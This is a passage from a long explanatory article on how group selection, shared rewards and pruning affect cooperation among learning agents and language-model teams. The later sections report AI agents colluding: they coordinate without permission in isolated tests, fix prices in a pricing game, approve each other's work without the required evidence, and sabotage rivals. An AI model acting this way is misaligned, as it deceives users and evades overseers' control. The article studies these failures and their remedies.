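| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Laying rate (eggs per hen per day) | 52% | 68% |

Mortality fell this far between the second and sixth generations, with most of the improvement by the third. In the sixth generation, unselected hens kept alone in cages had a mortality of 9.1%, so the selected birds survived about as well together as ordinary birds did alone. Muir concluded that farmers might no longer need to trim the hens' beaks. Most of the gain in eggs came from hens living longer, since the laying rate rose by less than a third while the number of eggs per hen more than doubled.

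Muir's design met nearly all the conditions under which group selection should work in theory. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists these as rare migration, small groups, closely related members and the complete extinction of failed groups, with no survivors breeding in new ones. Many biologists doubt that these conditions often occur together in nature, but a breeder or someone running software agents can impose all of them.

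The unselected hens lived alone, so they don't show how much mortality in shared cages might have fallen without selection. They also don't show what selecting the best individual layers would have done. Other experiments compare individual and group selection. The same review describes Wade's work on flour beetles, in which selecting whole groups for larger or smaller populations worked in both directions, while selecting individuals did not. Those groups were random, so relatedness can't explain the result. In Goodnight's experiment on *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of cress, leaf area also responded only to group selection.

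### Evolving a shared reward

The most detailed test on learning agents used the group's result to select only one part of each agent. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) combined reinforcement learning with evolution in two video games, each played by five agents for 1,000 steps.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate water supply is clean enough. Waste builds up in the water, and removing it earns nothing, so each agent does best by picking apples while others clean. Harvest works much like the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, in which over-picking strips the map of apples. Agents in both games could also give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

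Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a much smaller reward network, which produced an extra reward. The policy network learned from the sum of this extra reward and the agent's own apples and fines. The reward network's inputs were the recent rewards of all five players, smoothed over time. It had only two hidden units, and evolution rather than gradient descent set its 14 parameters.

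Learning happened quickly and evolution slowly. The policies learned by reinforcement learning throughout. From time to time, the program copied the more successful members of the population over the less successful ones and made small random changes to the learning settings and the reward networks. Wang and colleagues compared several versions of this:

- No reward network. Agents learned from their own apples and fines, and the program copied those that earned the most.
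- Individual reward networks. Each agent had its own, and both parts spread according to that agent's own earnings.
- A shared reward network. Reward networks formed a separate population. In each game, all five players received the same one, drawn from that population, and it spread according to the five players' total earnings. Policies still spread according to individual earnings.

The experiments also varied who played together. Random matching drew players from a population of 50 without regard to their behaviour. Assortative matching ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup, the ranking used the time an agent spent cleaning, and in Harvest it used how far the agent's earnings had fallen below the group's average.

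| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Close to 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | Same as above | Same as above |
| Individual | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | Very high | Very high |

Each score is the group's total. A group in Harvest scores 400 if all its agents pick apples as fast as they can. The shared network with random matching did as well as the individual networks with assortative matching, and as well as a reward that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand to make agents dislike unequal outcomes.

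Sorting made no difference without a reward network, although it helps cooperators in the two-group example. This is probably because reinforcement learning on individual earnings had already trained every agent to defect. Sorting can only preserve cooperation that already exists in some agents.

The result for the shared network is striking because selection on policies was still individual, so an agent that earned more than its groupmates still spread its policy. But every policy learned from rewards set by networks that had spread by raising group totals. Wang and colleagues argue that evolution in effect turned the group's long-term success into a short-term signal that agents could learn from. In Cleanup, the evolved networks mostly rewarded agents for other players' earnings. Harvest seemed to need a more complicated rule, perhaps to discourage over-picking.

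The shared version gives all five players the same reward function and also selects that function by the group's total, so comparing it with the individual version doesn't show whether both changes matter. Testing a shared reward function selected by one player's earnings, or separate reward functions selected by the group's total, would show whether they do.

The method also isn't group selection in the textbook sense, as Wang and colleagues point out, because the policies constantly switch between reward networks and no group survives as a unit. It assumes that every agent can see all the others' rewards, which real agents often can't. It worked with a reward network of 14 numbers, but evolving a large network this way would take many more games, because each game gives one score for the whole network.

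Wang and colleagues also tried reward networks that took each player's expected future rewards as inputs instead of observed rewards. When all five players shared one of these networks, they did better than with no reward network. But the results were generally worse and less stable than with observed rewards, probably because the agents first had to learn to predict well.

### Teams of language models

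Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested an idea from research on humans, that repeated interaction and rivalry between groups together produce more cooperation than either does alone. Six copies of a model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the two choices labelled neutrally, and either player could end a match early. There were three versions:

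- Repeated play. Every agent played every other, and its goal was the highest personal score.
- Group competition. Two teams of three played only against each other, and the goal was the highest team score.
- Both. Agents played teammates as well as opponents, and the goal was the highest personal and team score.

The table gives the share of moves that were cooperative, with the share for opening moves against an unidentified partner in brackets.

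| Model | Repeated play | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito 14B | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when the two conditions were combined, mainly because they cooperated with their teammates. Cogito cooperated most under group competition alone, but it answered questions about the game less accurately than the others, so it may not have understood how the conditions differed.

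These results show how agents respond to a team goal, not how selection between teams would change them, because nobody copied or discarded a team. The instructions alone could explain the rise. Under the payoffs in the prompt, a match between teammates earns their team 6 points a round if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. An agent that cares about the team's score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does. Cooperative opening moves make sense for the same reason. In the combined version, two of an agent's five possible partners were teammates, while under group competition none were.

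The system in *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to evolving teams, but it still picks their members one at a time. The paper calls the group the unit of evolution for coding agents that rewrite their own tools and working methods. In each generation, two parent agents study the combined records of their changes, failures and test results, and each produces a modified version of itself. The system reached 71.0% on a benchmark of real software repairs, compared with 56.7% for a method that evolved the same number of agents without sharing records.

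The program chose the parents by multiplying each agent's own score by the square root of a measure of how much its solved tasks differed from those of similar agents. A pair's joint result never decided whether the pair survived. The program also pooled the records automatically, so no agent could gain by withholding its own and there was no social dilemma. Weng and colleagues therefore show that sharing experience can help agents improve, but not that group selection protects sharing when agents have a reason to stop.

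No published study appears to have run a large population of language-model teams through a social dilemma, copied the weights of the best teams, discarded the rest and measured whether cooperation lasted. The closest evidence on language models is the work on evolving prompts cited in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. The case for selecting whole teams otherwise rests on theory and on experiments with small networks and farm animals.

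### What it costs to select groups

Selecting whole groups uses much less information than selecting individual agents from the same number of games. Twenty agents playing in five groups of four produce twenty individual scores but only five group scores. The 4,160 agents that Traulsen and Nowak's condition requires for groups of 64 would produce only 65 group scores. If luck or the difficulty of the task strongly affects a group's result, an operator has to run each group many times to be confident of discarding the right ones, and with language models each run costs money.

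The operator also loses some cooperators and copies some defectors. When the group with three cooperators replaces the group with one, the operator deletes the lone cooperator in the weaker group and copies the defector in the stronger group.

That step also leaves two identical groups, so repeating the procedure changes nothing and the defectors stay at 25%. If agents then go back to spreading by individual payoff, cooperation drops to 64% in one generation. To reduce defection further, the operator has to make the groups differ, for instance by shuffling the six cooperators and two defectors into two new groups. There is a 43% chance that both defectors land in the same group. The other group then has four cooperators, and copying it eliminates defection. Otherwise each group still has one defector, and the operator can shuffle again.

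Mixing therefore helps cooperation when selection acts only on whole groups, and hurts it when defectors can also spread within groups. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, a defector that moves into a group of cooperators can take over the group before it splits. Users who copy a successful assistant from another team would have the same effect. An operator who reshuffles teams would have to prevent individual copying between shuffles, or reshuffle often enough that copying has little time to spread defectors.

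Having too few groups can reverse the direction of selection. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* simulated selection among five commercial models, using their payoffs from a game in which six players build up a shared fund over ten rounds. Each player starts with 40 units, and if the fund falls short of 120, they may all lose what they have left. Players in the same group share the same risk, so those who contribute less always have a higher expected payoff, unless missing the target means certain loss. When the whole population was a single group of six, copying by payoff favoured the model that contributed least, and the group reached the target less often. In a population of 30 with randomly formed groups, a model that contributed exactly its fair share won at moderate and high risk. The selection rule was the same in both cases, but the single group had no other groups to be compared with.

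Group results also depend on more than cooperation. A team of skilled agents with one defector may beat a team of less capable cooperators, and an operator who copies the winning team copies the defector too. In the Price equation, differences in skill increase the variation in group payoffs but not the covariance between payoffs and cooperation. Selection between groups then protects cooperation only to the extent that cooperation determines which groups win. An operator can reduce this problem by comparing teams built from the same model on the same tasks.

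Competition between groups can lower cooperation across group boundaries. Phi-4 cooperated in 13% of its moves when it played only against the other team, compared with 21% when it played for itself. That may be fine if the teams are rivals in a contest. But if they share a service with limited capacity, a team that maximises its own total has the same reason as a selfish assistant to send requests at full speed, and selecting the most successful teams would reward it for doing so.

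## Training a group on a shared reward

A developer can also train on the group's result, without copying or discarding any members. With a shared reward, each member receives the group's total or average result, and reinforcement learning then works as usual.

In the four-agent game, every contributed unit raises the group's total by k − 1. If agent i cooperates with probability pᵢ, the expected total G and its response to pᵢ are

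$$G = n + (k-1)\sum_j p_j \qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial p_i} = k - 1 = +1$$

The agent's gradient on its own payoff was −0.5. The shared reward adds the 0.5 that each of the other three agents gains, which brings the gradient to +1. This gradient again doesn't depend on the other agents' probabilities of cooperating, so training pushes an agent towards cooperation even if the other three always defect.

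Shared reward also helps in the stag hunt where two agents get 4 each if both cooperate. Agents trained on their own payoffs learn to cooperate only if both start out cooperating more than half the time. When they are trained on the sum of their payoffs, cooperating raises the expected reward by 1 + 4p, where p is the probability that the partner cooperates. This is always positive, so the starting point no longer matters.

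In other games the starting point still matters. In the four-agent collective risk game, at least two agents must contribute for the group to benefit, and a lone contributor lowers the total reward from 4 to 3. If the other agents all contribute equally often, contributing raises the expected total only when they do so between about 5% and 77% of the time. Above that range, the group usually has enough contributors already. Agents that almost never contribute at the start will therefore stop altogether, even though they fully share the reward.

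### Mixing the group's result with an agent's own

Developers can give each agent a weighted mix of the group's average and its own payoff:

$$r_i = w\,\frac{G}{n} + (1-w)\,u_i$$

The gradient on pᵢ is then w(k − 1)/n − (1 − w)(n − k)/n, and the agent learns to cooperate only if

$$w > \frac{n-k}{n-1}$$

For the four-agent game, w, the weight on the group average, has to be above two thirds. Equal weights still train every agent to defect, but more slowly, with a gradient of −0.125 instead of −0.5. For 64 agents with k = 2, w has to be above 62/63, or about 98.4%. A reward that is 90% group average and 10% own payoff would lead all 64 to defect, because the average spreads the benefit of a contribution over the whole group, while the agent's own payoff falls by nearly the full cost.

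These thresholds apply when the developer mixes in the group's average reward. If the developer mixes in the group's total instead, they fall to one third for four agents and about 0.49 for 64. A developer who reports only "half team reward, half individual reward" therefore hasn't given enough information to tell whether training will push agents toward cooperation or away from it.

OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, used a weight of this kind called "team spirit". It ranged from 0, where each agent learned from its own reward, to 1, where each learned from the team's average. In a five-agent public goods game with k = 2, the weight would have to be above 0.75 for contributing to increase the reward an agent learns from. Dota 2 has different payoffs, so that threshold doesn't apply to it.

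### Working out who earned the reward

Despite these thresholds, some individual reward is useful because an agent learns much faster from a reward that depends mostly on its own actions. Under a shared reward, it has to work out how much of the group's result it caused, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

Suppose all four agents flip coins to decide whether to cooperate, so that the expected total is 6. In one game, three cooperate and one defects, for a total of 7. That is better than expected, so the update makes all four choices more likely, including the defection. Over many games, training does find the right direction, because the total averages 1 lower when an agent defects than when it cooperates. But the other three agents' choices move the total by a standard deviation of about 0.87, which makes that difference harder to detect. With 63 other agents, the standard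 deviation is about 4 and the difference is still 1, so training needs roughly 21 times as many games to detect it equally clearly.

Shared reward can also allow free-riding. If three members of a team reliably solve a task, the fourth gets the full reward whether or not it contributes, so training does nothing to improve its work. If the developer also penalizes long answers, the fourth agent learns to do as little as possible.

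The problem is worse when agents can't see each other's help. Malenfant and Richards study "hidden gifts" in a simple grid game. Each agent earns a reward for unlocking its own door, and the group earns a larger one if every door is unlocked. There is only one key, so an agent has to drop it after using it, and the others can't see that it did. Several leading algorithms, including some designed for groups, failed to learn this. Independent policy-gradient agents learned it when given a record of their own past actions, but the group algorithms still failed with the same record.

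A difference reward is one remedy. It pays each agent the group's total minus the total without that agent:

$$D_i = G - G_{-i}$$

In the four-agent game, removing a cooperator lowers the total by 2 and removing a defector lowers it by 1, whatever the others do. In the game with a total of 7, the three cooperators therefore receive 2 each and the defector receives 1. An agent that chooses by coin flip receives 1.5 on average, so the update makes the three cooperators more likely to cooperate and the defector less likely to defect. Cooperating still raises an agent's reward by exactly 1, as it does under the shared total, but the other agents' choices no longer add noise to that reward.

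The hard part is finding the total without the agent. In a game with a formula this takes one line of arithmetic, but a team of language models would have to repeat the task once without each member. Redundant work is also a problem. If two reviewers find the same fault in a program, removing either one leaves the total unchanged, so both receive zero even though the team needed one of them to find it.

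Having a judge estimate each agent's contribution is easier than calculating a true difference reward, but it brings back an incentive to compete. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that agents rewarded for their apparent contribution could learn to free-ride, claim credit falsely, or disguise their work so that others can't take credit for it. A true difference reward doesn't reward these behaviors unless they change the group's result, but a judge that agents can impress may reward them anyway.

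### Training language models as a team

Most groups of language models have worked together only because their prompts told them to. Epoch AI, in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), predicted that this would not last. One method for training them together is MAGRPO, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It extends GRPO, the method that produced greedy play when Piche and colleagues trained each agent on its own reward, and changes what the agents receive. It works like this:

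1. The program picks a task and gives each agent its own prompt, such as one half of a writing job. Each agent is a separate model with its own parameters.
2. Every agent writes a group of alternative responses. The program combines the agents' first responses into one joint answer, their second responses into another, and so on.
3. A reward model scores each joint answer as a whole. If the task has several turns, the agents see new prompts and continue, and the program adds up the scores.
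4. The program subtracts the average score of the group from each joint answer's score. The result is the advantage.
5. Every agent's update uses the same advantage. Each model becomes more likely to produce its own part of a joint answer that beat the average, and less likely to produce its part of one that fell short.

Suppose four joint answers score 80, 60, 50 and 50. The average is 60, so the advantages are +20, 0, −10 and −10. Training reinforces both agents' contributions to the first answer with the same +20 advantage, even if one contribution was mediocre and the other was responsible for the high score. MAGRPO has no difference reward and relies on averaging over many samples to separate the agents' contributions.

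In the writing experiments, two small Qwen3 models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, worked without seeing each other's text. In one task, they summarised Reddit posts, one briefly and the other in detail. In the other, they wrote the introduction to a scientific paper from its abstract. One covered the background and the other covered the methods and experiments. The reward combined the lengths of the two texts, the overlap in their vocabulary, and the use of transition words. The table compares MAGRPO with four ways of prompting models without this training.

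| Method | Summaries, score | Introductions, score | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model does everything | 36.7% | 44.9% | About 6.5 s |
| Two agents in parallel | 23.2% | 59.6% | 2.1 s |
| One agent after the other | 21.7% | 87.7% | 4.3 s |
| One round of discussion | 22.3% | 76.6% | 4.3 s |
| MAGRPO | 94.5% | 93.1% | 2.1 s |

The trained pair was as fast as two untrained agents working in parallel, and on introductions it outscored agents that could read each other's drafts. The trained agents had learned to fit their halves together without communicating. But MAGRPO trained them on exactly what the scores measure, and the other methods had no such training, so any kind of reinforcement learning would probably produce some of the gap. The scores also count transition words, which are weak evidence of good writing.

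The tasks weren't social dilemmas either, since neither writer gained anything by letting the other down. Liu and colleagues describe their agents as having no self-interest. Their results show that shared reward is practical for language models, but not how well it works when an agent is tempted to defect.

Another method, MAPoRL, gives agents partly overlapping rewards. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, applied it to debates in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. A separate model, the verifier, estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. An agent's reward for an answer combines the verifier's score for that answer with the average score of all the agents' answers in later turns.

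In a three-turn debate with equal weight on every turn, the group's later answers make up two thirds of an agent's reward for the first turn, half for the second and none for the third. Park and colleagues give an example in which one agent's opening answer scores 0.18, while the group averages about 0.58 in the next turn and 0.94 in the last. With equal weights, that agent would receive about 0.57 for its opening because the later discussion went well, while an agent that opened with 0.99 would receive about 0.84. An agent's own answer still affects its reward, which makes credit easier to assign than in MAGRPO, and the agent has a reason to help others improve while turns remain.

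Park and colleagues also use a small game to show why training one member alone isn't enough. Acting independently earns an agent more at first than collaborating (say, 0.6 rather than 0.3), but enough collaboration unlocks a reward of 1 for everyone. With those rewards, in the simplest version, an agent whose partner collaborates with a fixed probability should collaborate only if that probability is at least 75%. In longer simulations with partners that collaborated 50%, 60% or 70% of the time, the trained agent mostly avoided collaborating. Two agents that learned together collaborated far more.

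The agents could learn to cooperate on mostly individual rewards because a large enough joint reward turns their game into a stag hunt. The four-agent game is not a stag hunt.

### When the partner doesn't share the reward

An agent trained on the group's total reward has no incentive to learn to defend itself. In the four-agent game, cooperating, even with defectors, raises its reward by 1. Defecting to punish a defector would lower the total further, so a shared reward trains unconditional cooperation and discourages retaliation.

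Piche and colleagues provide the clearest test of this in language models. The cooperators that did badly against greedy opponents in Trust-and-Split, the game about dividing coins with hidden values, had been trained on the sum of both players' rewards. They earned 49.9 a round with each other, almost the maximum of 50, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. Agents trained to reciprocate lost far less to greedy opponents.

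The greedy agent earns 50.6 against a cooperator, only 0.7 more than cooperators earn from each other, while its partner loses more than 32. If users copied whichever agent earned more, greedy agents would spread through a population of these cooperators, slowly at first because the gain is so small. They would spread faster as they became common, because against a greedy partner, a greedy agent earns 10 more than a cooperator does.

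A stricter test would train each of the cooperators on its own reward. No such experiment seems to exist for language models. Judging by the payoffs, cooperation would decline, because these partners don't punish greedy claims. The decline could be slow to start, as it is for any agent that almost never defects. The reward networks that Wang and colleagues evolved in a sense avoid this problem by rewarding agents for other players' earnings throughout learning.

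### Whether the habit carries over

Agents that learned to help each other by training on a shared reward might keep doing so when a developer scores them separately, possibly without permission.

This question became urgent after July 2026, when OpenAI agents began to cooperate during internal security tests in which they were supposed to work in isolation. In August, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, found that agents with separate scores had sometimes given up their own results to help others (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026). That is hard to explain if each agent had learned only to maximise its own score.

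*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the cooperation to training. OpenAI trains some systems in which several agents communicate while working on the same task. In rare cases during training, it found that agents without those communication tools found other ways to collaborate, which it believes "started due to generalization from multi-agent training". The paper doesn't say how OpenAI had rewarded those agents, the most important detail here.

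Outside commentators have hypothesised that agents that learn to help each other under a shared reward might still do so under separate scores, because training leaves them with habits that they don't reconsider in every new situation. Suppose five agents each submit an answer and all receive the number of correct answers as their reward. One of them has a 10% chance of solving its own task, but could instead raise each of the other four agents' chances by 5 percentage points. Helping raises the expected number of correct answers by 0.1, so the shared reward favours it. With separate scores, an agent that helps gives up its 10% chance and gains nothing.

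A rival explanation is that the agents learned to follow instructions, without being rewarded for self-sacrifice. Developers train some agents as subagents, which carry out parts of a task for a coordinating agent. If the developer rewards a subagent according to the coordinator's result, the subagent usually earns the most reward by following instructions. It may then learn to follow any instruction it comes across, including a request from a stranger. Anderson notes that subagent training is the only kind of multi-agent training that the labs have publicly described, which favours this explanation. Subagents don't normally submit answers of their own, so they wouldn't have learned from this training how to give up a score for the group.

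If shared reward explains why agents help, they should help more when they expect the group to gain more, whereas if they are following instructions, they should help more when another agent asks firmly, whatever the likely benefit. The incident seems to include both kinds of behaviour, as some agents took on assignments from others while some reasoned for themselves about what would help the group. OpenAI plans to use training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This remedy fits the instruction explanation better, and might do little about an agent that decides to help without being asked.

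Experiments at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show that capable agents don't always cooperate smoothly when someone puts them together. Anthropic, in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published in August, describes several tests with groups, or "swarms", of agents:

- Forty-five agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and discussed their findings on a shared forum. Using Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, against 21 for independent agents that used about a quarter as much text. But roughly half of the swarm's flaws were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. In the places both searched, the two methods cost about the same per flaw.
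- Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. Agents based on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, made conflicting changes to the same files and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got their changes accepted, mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their work accepted, and every swarm's game was bad.
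- Agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.
- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment.
- Three copies of one model had to convert the same program into three different languages, and none knew about the others at first. Every model tested began to sabotage its rivals' work. Runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

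The job queue poses the same dilemma as the shared service that assistants send requests to at full speed, and the agents did about as badly as they could. Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge" from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent individually.

These swarms are a poor control group for OpenAI's agents, because the tasks were different, the models came from different companies, and Anthropic doesn't describe how much multi-agent training its own models had. So they can't support some commentators' argument that OpenAI's agents must have had special training because Anthropic's showed no comparable drive to help. Anderson adds that Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, though less seriously, and thinks Anthropic probably does similar subagent training.

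Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that the company trained agents with separate tasks on a summed reward, or that this kind of reward produces self-sacrifice later. A direct experiment would train one copy of a model on the group's total score, a second on its own score with the same means of communication, and a third as a subagent. All three would then face separately scored tasks in which helping others lowered their own score. The researchers could vary how much the others stood to gain and whether anyone asked for help. If the first copy helped unasked and the other two didn't, that would support the shared-reward hypothesis.

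### Cooperation against the user

Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic gave between three and eight agents identical costs in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. They didn't need a shared reward, because in a repeated game each seller gains by keeping prices high as long as the others do.

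*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, a 2026 study by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, added a joint bonus. According to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, pairs of agents each solved a series of ten tasks and checked each other's work. Their instructions allowed them to approve the work only after reading the other agent's complete log. The logs averaged 5,289 characters and the agents could exchange at most 1,000 per round, so they were only permitted to reject the work. But both agents earned points whenever either one's verdict matched the truth, and the work was usually correct, so approving it usually earned points for both.

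The user had asked for checked work, but across ten models, pairs approved each other's work without the evidence at some point in about 94% of the series, and in 66% of all rounds. Some pairs openly agreed to do this, and others did so without discussing it.

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculate the incentive to break the rule in *PROVE*. If the partner's work is correct 87% of the time and a correct verdict is worth 10 points, approving without evidence earns 8.7 points on average and following the rule earns 1.3. An agent rewarded only for its own verdicts would face the same choice, so sharing the bonus can't be the whole cause. Sharing does mean that each agent also gains when its partner breaks the rule. The incentive grows as agents get better at their tasks, because an agent that follows the rule is then wrong more often.

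Agents can keep approving unverified work after the reward ends. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, saved the histories of pairs that had begun to do this and resumed them after telling the agents that the reward had ended. Depending on the model, the pairs still approved each other's work in 56%, 97% or 100% of rounds. When a fresh agent replaced one of the pair and there was no reward, the newcomer never approved unverified work, but its experienced partner usually did. Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour, so it was stored in their records and not in their parameters. Lifting the message limit also worked. Once the agents could send complete logs, they rejected nearly all the faulty work that Cahyono planted.

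Luo and colleagues instead trained the behaviour out of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, partly by assigning credit more precisely. They rewarded each verdict according to the evidence behind it, regardless of whether an unsupported guess turned out to be right. Each message earned the average of both agents' verdict rewards, because it affected what each agent could check. An agent's work on its own task earned a reward for that task alone. The share of rounds in which both agents approved unverified work fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable loss in the number of tasks they solved. When a trained agent worked with an untrained one that approved everything, the trained agent kept withholding its approval and its partner kept approving.

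## Removing agents from a group

Operators who select agents or whole groups usually replace the ones they discard, so the population stays the same size. Pruning deletes members of a group, or the links they use to send each other messages, without replacing them.

Operators usually remove agents from a group to cut costs. If every agent messages every other, a group of four sends 12 messages a round and a group of eight sends 56, and the operator pays for each message to be read. In *AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), groups based on Llama 3 8B read about 70 times as much text as a single agent, but their accuracy was only 1.6 percentage points higher.

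Many of the messages between agents are also redundant, meaning that the group would do at least as well without them. In *Cut the Crap*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) randomly deleted 10% to 30% of the links between four GPT-3.5 Turbo agents, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by up to 2.83%.

### How AgentDropout decides what to cut

AgentDropout treats a group as a network that works for several rounds, usually two. Some links carry messages within a round, and others carry them from one round to the next. The method leaves the language models unchanged and trains only a weight between 0 and 1 for each link:

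1. Every weight starts at 0.5. The weight is the probability that the link appears when the program draws a trial network.
2. The program draws 10 or 20 trial networks, has the group answer practice questions with each, and scores the answers. A policy gradient then raises the weights of links that appeared in successful networks. This stage adjusts only the links within rounds.
3. For each round, the program adds up the weights of all the links into and out of each agent and drops the agents with the lowest sums. An agent can therefore sit out one round and take part in another.
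4. The program resets the remaining weights to 0.5 and trains them again, this time including the links between rounds. It also applies a penalty that favours simpler networks.
5. It deletes the weakest links and uses the resulting network for all later questions.

In the main experiments, steps 3 and 5 each removed 10% or 20% of what was there, and training needed only 40 practice questions. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of questions about general knowledge, maths and programming, and the average number of tokens the Llama agents read per set.

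| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | DeepSeek-V3 | Tokens read (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 64.2% | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.07 million |
| Full group | 65.7% | 90.8% | 92.7% | 4.7 million |
| AgentPrune | 66.5% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 4.2 million |
| AgentDropout | 68.7% | 91.6% | 93.7% | 3.3 million |

AgentPrune, the earlier method from *Cut the Crap*, also trains weights on links, but it removes only links and uses the same pattern in every round. In its developers' tests, it matched the accuracy of the best existing networks on one benchmark for $5.60 instead of $43.70.

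These groups had many more agents and links than they needed. When AgentDropout used a dropout rate of 80% for both agents and links, the Llama group still scored 66.0%, slightly more than the full group.

It is less clear that the learned weights pick the right things to cut. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 2 points when they replaced either of AgentDropout's two dropout steps with random choices. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five pruning methods with the same starting groups, models and prompts, and compared each with random pruning of the same amount. AgentDropout raised accuracy by 0.53 points, and random pruning raised it by 0.67. AgentPrune raised it by 0.70 points, against 0.52 for random pruning, but made the agents read more text because it added an agent that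 reads everyone's output before deciding. Scores on one benchmark varied by 0.6 to 2.1 points between identical runs, so none of these differences means much. The tests used small models, and stronger ones might behave differently.

### Why the choice of score matters in a social dilemma

In the four-agent game, by contrast, it matters a lot which agent the operator removes. Suppose the group has three cooperators, who earn 1.5 each, and one defector, who earns 2.5. The operator wants to remove one agent and keep the multiplier at 2.

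| Rule | Agent removed | Group total | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 7 | 1.75 |
| Lowest individual score | A cooperator | 5 | 1.67 |
| Lowest difference reward | The defector | 6 | 2 |

After the operator cuts a cooperator, the two remaining cooperators earn 1.33 each and the defector earns 2.33. Applying the same rule again removes another cooperator and lowers the average payoff to 1.5. A third cut leaves only the defector, with a payoff of 1. Difference rewards, which measure how much the group's total would fall without each agent, are 2 for each cooperator and 1 for the defector, so cutting the agent with the lowest difference reward removes the defector first.

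Removing either the defector or a cooperator lowers the group's total, so it makes sense only if agents cost money to run. If running an agent costs between 1 and 2 per round, removing the defector saves money, but removing a cooperator loses money.

The rule can also change behaviour if the agents know about it. An agent that expects the operator to cut the lowest scorer has a second reason to defect, because defecting keeps it ahead of its groupmates.

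Removing the agent with the lowest difference reward can still remove the wrong one, because difference rewards measure what each agent adds to the current group. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and non-contributors keep an extra 1. With three contributors and one non-contributor, the total is 9. It would be 6 without the non-contributor and 7 without one of the contributors, so a contributor is removed. That raises the average payoff but removes the group's safety margin, since the total drops from 7 to 2 if one of the two remaining contributors stops contributing.

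Difference rewards also can't identify agents that protect the group only when someone defects. If all four agents are cooperating, each has a difference reward of 2, whether it would retaliate against a defector or let itself be exploited. An agent that gives up reward to punish others may even seem to harm the group, since punishment lowers the total before any benefit appears.

### Protecting required roles

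Ordinary teams have a similar problem with members that matter only occasionally. Suppose a checker catches a serious mistake in one task out of twenty. There is a 60% chance that ten test tasks include no such mistake, and the checker then seems to contribute nothing.

In *Roles with Rails*, Ge and Guo (2026) limit which roles their program can delete. Each role has a card that lists its skills, the kind of messages it sends, and whether it is protected. The role that writes the final answer and any required checkers are always protected. The program can add or remove a role, but it keeps the change only if the group still has the necessary skills, compatible messages, a way to check work, someone to write the final answer, and the right answer format. The changed group must also score higher on the task.

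To decide which unprotected roles to consider for removal, the program estimates each role's difference reward by running the task without it. One run can be misleading, so the program moves the role's long-term score only part of the way toward each new estimate. For example, if new results have a weight of 0.1, one estimate of −3 lowers a role's score from 2 to 1.5.

The method was 1.5 points more accurate than the best fixed group with GPT-4o Mini and 5.5 points more accurate with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but 0.7 points less accurate with Qwen3 8B. Protection from removal depends on the function of an agent's role, not on how the agent treats the others. If the defector in the four-agent game also wrote the group's final answer, the program could not remove it.

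All of these methods learn from the group's result, so they avoid the mistake of ranking agents by their own payoffs. But their developers mostly tested them on tasks where every agent has the same goal and only accuracy counts. No agent could gain by defecting, so the results don't show whether cooperation would survive pruning when agents are tempted to defect. In the closest test, Zhang, Yue and colleagues used hostile agents to attack groups in two ways and found that AgentPrune improved performance by 3.5% to 10.8%, but the other agents still had no reason to defect.

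### Cooperation after members leave

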